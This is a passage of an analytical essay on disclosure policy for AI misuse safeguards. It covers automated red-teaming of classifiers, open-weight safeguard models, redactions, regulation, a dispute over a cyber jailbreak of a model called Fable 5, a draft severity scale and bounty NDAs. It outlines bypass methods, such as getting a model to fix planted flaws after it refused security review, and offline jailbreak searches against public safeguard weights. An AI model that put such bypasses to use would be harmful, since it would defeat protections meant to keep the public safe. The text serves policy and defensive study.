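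In October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated system to attack its own biology classifiers. The company compared the system with human testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. It took one to two days, while people had taken weeks to months.

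This result suggests that a developer can do much of its testing in private, which Anderson doubted was possible for ordinary software. It also means that Anthropic's production classifiers had weaknesses that an automated method could find within two days. The company plans to publish more about the method, and a determined attacker might build something similar before then.

### Safeguard models that anyone can download

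Some developers publish the part that others guard most closely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, like Meta's Llama Guard, has public weights, so any company can run it on its own computers. OpenAI also has an internal model for the same purpose, the Safety Reasoner, which it keeps private. In OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company compared them on two public tests of content moderation, using the score

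*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged items that really break the rules and *R* is the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags.

| Model | Weights | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Public | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Public | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | Private | 82.8% | 81.3% |

OpenAI's private model scores at most two points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard, so OpenAI has released most of its capability for ordinary moderation. The scores are less informative about misuse filters. If half of a test's items break the rules and precision and recall are both 82.9%, the model wrongly flags 17% of the harmless items. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless requests would wrongly flag 1.7 million of them. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of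 high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

When a safeguard's weights are public, an attacker can do the whole search for a jailbreak on a private copy. The attacker would avoid the $132,000 that a 50-flag ban might have added to the cost of attacking Anthropic's classifiers, and would need only a few live requests to confirm that the jailbreak works. Companies also can't easily hide which public safeguard they use, as AP-Test showed.

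Defenders gain a filter they might not be able to build themselves. A hospital can run it without sending patients' messages to another company, and researchers can study its mistakes without anyone's permission. But it is harder to repair than a hosted filter, because OpenAI can publish a better version but can't install it for everyone who downloaded the old one. Swire thought public disclosure of flaws was most valuable in this situation.

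gpt-oss-safeguard differs from most classifiers in a way that Kerckhoffs might have liked. It doesn't have one fixed set of rules. The company using it writes a policy in plain language, and the model reasons from the policy to decide whether a text breaks it. The method is thus public, while the policy can stay secret and the company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

But a policy is still a poor substitute for a cipher key. Two companies that want to block help with nerve agents will write similar policies, so an attacker can guess the policy and practice against that guess. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to get it past the model under one policy could probably do the same under many others. Rewriting the policy helps most when the rule was wrong, and much less when the model misinterpreted the request.

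### Redactions and the reasons given

Anthropic sometimes marks where it has removed information about its safeguards. Its February Risk Report left out a whole subsection on one protection against biological and chemical misuse. It also left out one of eight ways an attacker might get help, and parts of the passages on exemptions and threat intelligence. The company gave "public safety considerations" as the reason for most of these removals. Attackers can see that Anthropic has a defense it hasn't described, which might make them slightly more cautious.

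Anthropic says it redacts text both to limit misuse and to protect commercial information. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it cites sensitive intellectual property and the wish not to tell "threat actors" too much about its current protections. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. Public readers can't always tell which reason applies. Labeling each removal, as the Risk Report mostly does, at least lets them ask whether a particular safety claim is plausible.

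Some outsiders can check what developers withhold from the public. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers state that they saw five passages missing from the public version of the document they reviewed. Their access concerned risks from the models themselves, not misuse filters, but the same arrangement could work for safeguards.

Anthropic's Risk Report discloses that a large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and that a few hundred other users have exemptions too. Users of a version for people with US security clearances can also work without the classifiers. Anthropic didn't name the life sciences company, presumably because a stolen account there would be valuable. Publishing the number but not the name seems sensible, because the public can see how many people could get around the classifiers and thieves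 don't learn which company to target.

Anthropic's reason for revealing a gap in its monitoring is less clear. In May 2025, it had said it was using powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact. In its Risk Report, it disclosed that it had given this work less emphasis because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. This disclosure makes the company's other statements more credible, but it also weakens deterrence, because attackers who had feared later detection learned that it was less likely.

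### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. As METR's excerpts show, the framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds. It must also describe the company's approach to mitigations. The law doesn't require companies to publish blocking thresholds, classifier weights or false positive rates, so a company can comply fully while telling a blocked user almost nothing.

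California's SB 53 lets companies make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows the California law.

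The European Union's Code of Practice relies more on a regulator. Signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials can read details that would be risky to publish. They also publish summaries when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, but they can remove details that would undermine a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code also asks them to maintain suitable safety mitigations throughout a model's life.

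The California law and the European Code both accept that some secrecy is legitimate, but they check it differently. The California law lets the public see that something was removed and the reason given. The public may see less under the European Code, but a regulator sees more. Neither check works well unless someone with technical knowledge compares the removed text with the reason for removing it.

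Legal penalties may also make public frameworks vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises to fix every serious jailbreak within a week could be fined for taking eight days, so it may prefer to promise only to respond "as appropriate", which carries much less risk of a fine.

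### Scores for published frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Other AI companies had already adopted much of what was missing, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

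Many of the lost points came from wording such as "may consider", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why. The need to keep information from attackers can't justify this, because a list of changes to a policy reveals nothing about how to fool a classifier.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of seven experts to grade companies on a wider range of evidence. The table shows its grades for the same five developers.

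| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D |

Information sharing covers much more than safeguards, including system prompts, incident reports and positions on regulation. The panel also considered only evidence up to June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect Fable 5's hidden safeguard or the detailed list that Anthropic published in July.

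These grades don't measure how hard a model is to misuse. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B− for information sharing, yet FAR.AI's random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic shared the most, and the search found none for its model either. Openness evidently doesn't make a system easy to break, but four companies are too few to show whether it helps or hurts. The more open companies also seem to have spent more on their defenses, which makes the effect of openness harder to isolate.

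Both sets of scores depend on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match actual practice, and that their method checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. Presentation can also mislead. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 had a similar problem.

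The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report disclosed that the company's biology classifiers had not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million conversations. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published during that period, explained how the classifiers worked and described exemptions from them in some detail. Its public text on exemptions didn't mention the contractors, although Anthropic had redacted part of that passage, so even a careful reader of the public version would have missed the gap.

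## Who is told about flaws, and on what terms

A developer can share details with selected people instead of publishing them or keeping them inside the company. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often follow coordinated disclosure, telling the maker first and publishing after an agreed time for repair. AI developers have no settled equivalent for jailbreaks. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial model from all its users.

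### The Amazon report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards soon after its release on June 9. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the flaws when the researchers asked for ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for flaws in other people's software.

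Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government then gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat but no details. A letter that afternoon barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

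The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how many more. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

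### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as minor and already known. The company says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and argues that recalling models over such flaws would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

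Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris agreed that the researchers had seen normal defensive work. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code similarly. Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of what the paper contained.

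Administration officials seem to have been worried about what else a bypass might unlock, whereas Anthropic was measuring what this one had unlocked. One official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, the more capable model behind Fable 5's safeguards. The officials' concern is reasonable, because a safeguard that fails on something ordinary may also fail on something dangerous. But one narrow bypass is weak evidence of a wider failure, especially when the developer deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic thinks Amazon's technique unlocked only requests of that kind.

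A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown wouldn't have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. The source also accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Kahn writes that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't judge how much time the company had.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, which he said the law didn't require for this type of letter. People who haven't seen the evaluation can't tell whether officials knew about anything worse than Amazon's technique.

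Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The new classifier blocks the technique, but it also interrupts programmers doing the kind of work she wanted to protect. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other wordings.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

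Part of the problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a common scale it is developing with other companies. The scale uses four axes to place a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

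| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
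| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. A developer can raise this level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

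Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this logic, Amazon's technique would probably get CJS-0 too, since other models could do the same work. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, not how capable the model behind the safeguards is, so applying it would settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favor. That may well be the right measure, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wrote the draft scale.

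The discoverability axis factors secrecy into the rating. This is partly reasonable because fewer attackers can use a technique that only one trustworthy person knows. But that person's silence doesn't stop others from finding it. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently discovers a confidential jailbreak, the chance that it has been discovered reaches 45% after 60 days and 84% after 180. A low score given because a jailbreak is confidential should therefore expire.

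The draft is also unclear about how to score a simple technique that a reporter keeps private. It gives a full score to anything so easy to find that it is effectively public, and a zero to anything a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique seems to have met both descriptions before the press reported it. Developers plan to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, so if keeping a technique confidential lowers its rating, a researcher who wants a fast fix has a reason to publish.

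Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, calls the four axes a solid foundation but doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies it rates. It also cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Organizations used those scores for years to decide what to repair first, although the scores didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or which systems it exposed. The four axes also don't capture how much more dangerous the same jailbreak is in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. This objection holds even though the article's author helped found a rival scoring project and recommends it as a home for the work.

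### What bounty programs allow researchers to say

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks in their biology safeguards, on condition of confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to five prohibited questions without triggering moderation. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000, but it still requires applicants to sign an NDA.

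*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement for its biology program forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which runs the AI Security Leaderboard.

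The terms for cybersecurity are very different from those for biology. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a program in which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA, though it doesn't pay for reports. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down the model over a cyber jailbreak.

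Safety also justifies keeping prompts and answers confidential for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A working biology jailbreak could help someone do harm that no software update can repair, while defenders can often patch the flaws that a cyber jailbreak helps someone find. This difference is a weaker reason to forbid researchers to say that a jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix.

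Other reporting programs leave jailbreaks out. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hijacked agents, but excluded jailbreaks and referred interested researchers to its private campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they have.

The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's general bounty give an email address for reporting jailbreaks, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a person outside the bounties has no safe way to report a biology jailbreak directly. In the rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it's unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, which are outside the program's scope.

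An address for reporting flaws is of little use if nobody answers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One unanswered message doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a company should be especially careful not to miss reports this serious.

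### Google's reasons for a different route

Google launched a bounty program for AI products in October 2025 that excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company still encouraged researchers to report jailbreaks, but didn't consider a reward program the right way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asked people to use the feedback tools inside its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

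Google's argument has some merit. A bounty works best when a report identifies one flaw that the company can fix with one change. Many jailbreaks exploit a general weakness, so a company could pay for reports of a hundred variations without making its system much safer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that repairs have to be slow, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report partly supports both sides. The company had a new classifier within three weeks, but the classifier's extra false positives suggest that a more precise repair would have taken longer.

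Even if Google is right about rewards, its feedback tools are a poor substitute for a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it. Google doesn't acknowledge the report or say whether it will act. A company can accept and answer detailed reports without paying for them.

### The case for limited embargoes

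Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to replace indefinite silence with a limited embargo, during which the researcher tells only the people who need to know. Their preferred NDA would cover full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Developers would also accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals.

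Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is dangerous, because anyone could use it to collect harmful information. At the 1% daily rate of rediscovery, waiting ten days for a fix leaves about a 10% chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak first, whereas publishing the details on the first day gives it to every attacker who reads them.

An embargo protects less once the developer has fixed the flaw. The best argument for keeping it in place is that old jailbreaks help people invent new ones, as the reworded jailbreaks in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests showed. Withholding the full prompts, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a general description can also give an attacker ideas. Davies and colleagues accepted a similar risk when they published the main idea of Boundary Point Jailbreaking without the working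 code.

Requiring researchers to keep flaws secret also carries risks. Capable researchers may refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to complaints about OpenAI's on the forum Hacker News. Others may post their jailbreaks publicly out of frustration, or sell them. Online complaints don't show how many researchers stay away, but a reporting program gets no findings from those who do.

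Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help people sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer this as a possible explanation for unanswered messages, but give no case in which a developer ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports on behalf of many developers. It would grade each report against a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988,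 including arranging embargoes and publishing advisories after flaws are fixed.

A clearinghouse would make it harder for one company to suppress a report or quietly lower its rating. But it would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for thieves. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting prompts once the affected developers confirmed their fixes, though it would then have less material for training better classifiers.

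### Sharing a jailbreak with other developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, so a private report to one developer can leave the rest exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the biology NDAs are ambiguous about whether a researcher may warn a second company. If the researcher stays silent to avoid breaching an NDA, the second company's users remain at risk until the company finds the flaw itself.

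Developers can also warn each other about flaws. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a count of the jailbreaks shared and the fixes that followed.

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. It lets independent researchers involve a third party without waiting for a new clearinghouse. But the project is at an early stage and can't make developers respond.

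Outside evaluators can set their own terms for disclosure. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses in cyber or biology safeguards much like ordinary security flaws. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

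Transluce handles disclosure of problems such as flattery and deception case by case, because there may be no specific repair to wait for and publicity may help customers choose safer products. It also withholds details that would mainly help attackers. Unlike developers, who use secrecy to protect a defense, Transluce sometimes keeps some of its attacks private so it can check later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.

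### Access for governments and outside evaluators

Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US agencies early access and help from its technical staff in testing new models and safeguards. The agencies will also be able to test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response to significant jailbreaks.

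In addition to these promises, an executive order of June 2 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the framework, which makes it less voluntary than it sounds. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI had already delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners.

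Privileged access didn't prevent the June dispute. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release, and that the government hadn't objected. Three days after the launch, the government demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model over a technique that seems to have required no knowledge of how the classifiers worked. The earlier testers either hadn't found anything like it or hadn't considered it serious.

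Inside knowledge should help testers find flaws they would otherwise miss, but Anthropic doesn't say in its accounts of the Fable 5 tests how often that happened. A government laboratory could measure the effect by attacking a commercial classifier twice, first as an ordinary customer and then with knowledge of the classifier's rules and scores. The MELON experiment measured this effect for a research defense. Publishing the two success rates would show how much the developer's secrecy protected the classifier, and would reveal little about how to attack it.

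The AI Security Institute recommends that developers state which attackers their safeguards should stop, gather evidence that the safeguards stop them, and repeat the assessment regularly. Outsiders can collect some of this evidence or check the developer's. The institute also sees value in giving third parties the full argument that the safeguards are sufficient and publishing a redacted version. Readers of the public version would then at least know that someone outside the company had examined the missing parts.

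Evaluators may have to give up some freedom to publish in return for access, so those who know the most about a safeguard may be the most restricted in what they can disclose. Transluce warns in its policy that privileged access can come with an NDA or other terms that override its usual rules, including the 60-day limit. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as such an agreement allows.

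### Whether closed review can replace public scrutiny

People who cite Kerckhoffs's principle in favor of openness expect public designs to attract more scrutiny. Closed review has fewer reviewers, though each may know more. Suppose an outsider working alone has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in a filter. Six outsiders would then have a 26% chance of finding it, and 60 would have a 95% chance. If full access doubles each reviewer's chance to 10%, six reviewers would have a 47% chance, and about 29 would match the 60 outsiders.

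This calculation assumes that reviewers search independently. A small group chosen by one company may share the same training and miss the same flaws, so each member would contribute less than calculated. In a public bounty, many participants may repeat the same well-known attacks. Developers can combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier program that invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company hadn't yet deployed publicly, so it could fix flaws before attackers had access.

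Closed review is much worse at settling disagreements. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper in June, and Anthropic had sent it to her. She was well qualified, having helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, but other experts had to take her word for what the paper contained. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made the conflict worse. A panel that both sides had agreed on before the dispute would have been harder to dismiss.

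The public also had to rely on Anthropic for the government's technical assessment. The company said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model, unless officials thought even very strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable. A short public statement from CAISI could have clarified this without describing the safeguards.

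Private reports may also put too little pressure on a developer to act. Anthropic's slow repairs of privately reported jailbreaks suggest this, as does Ross Anderson's experience with an unresponsive vendor. Under the biology NDAs, a developer that delays a repair doesn't have to worry that the researcher will publish after 60 days.
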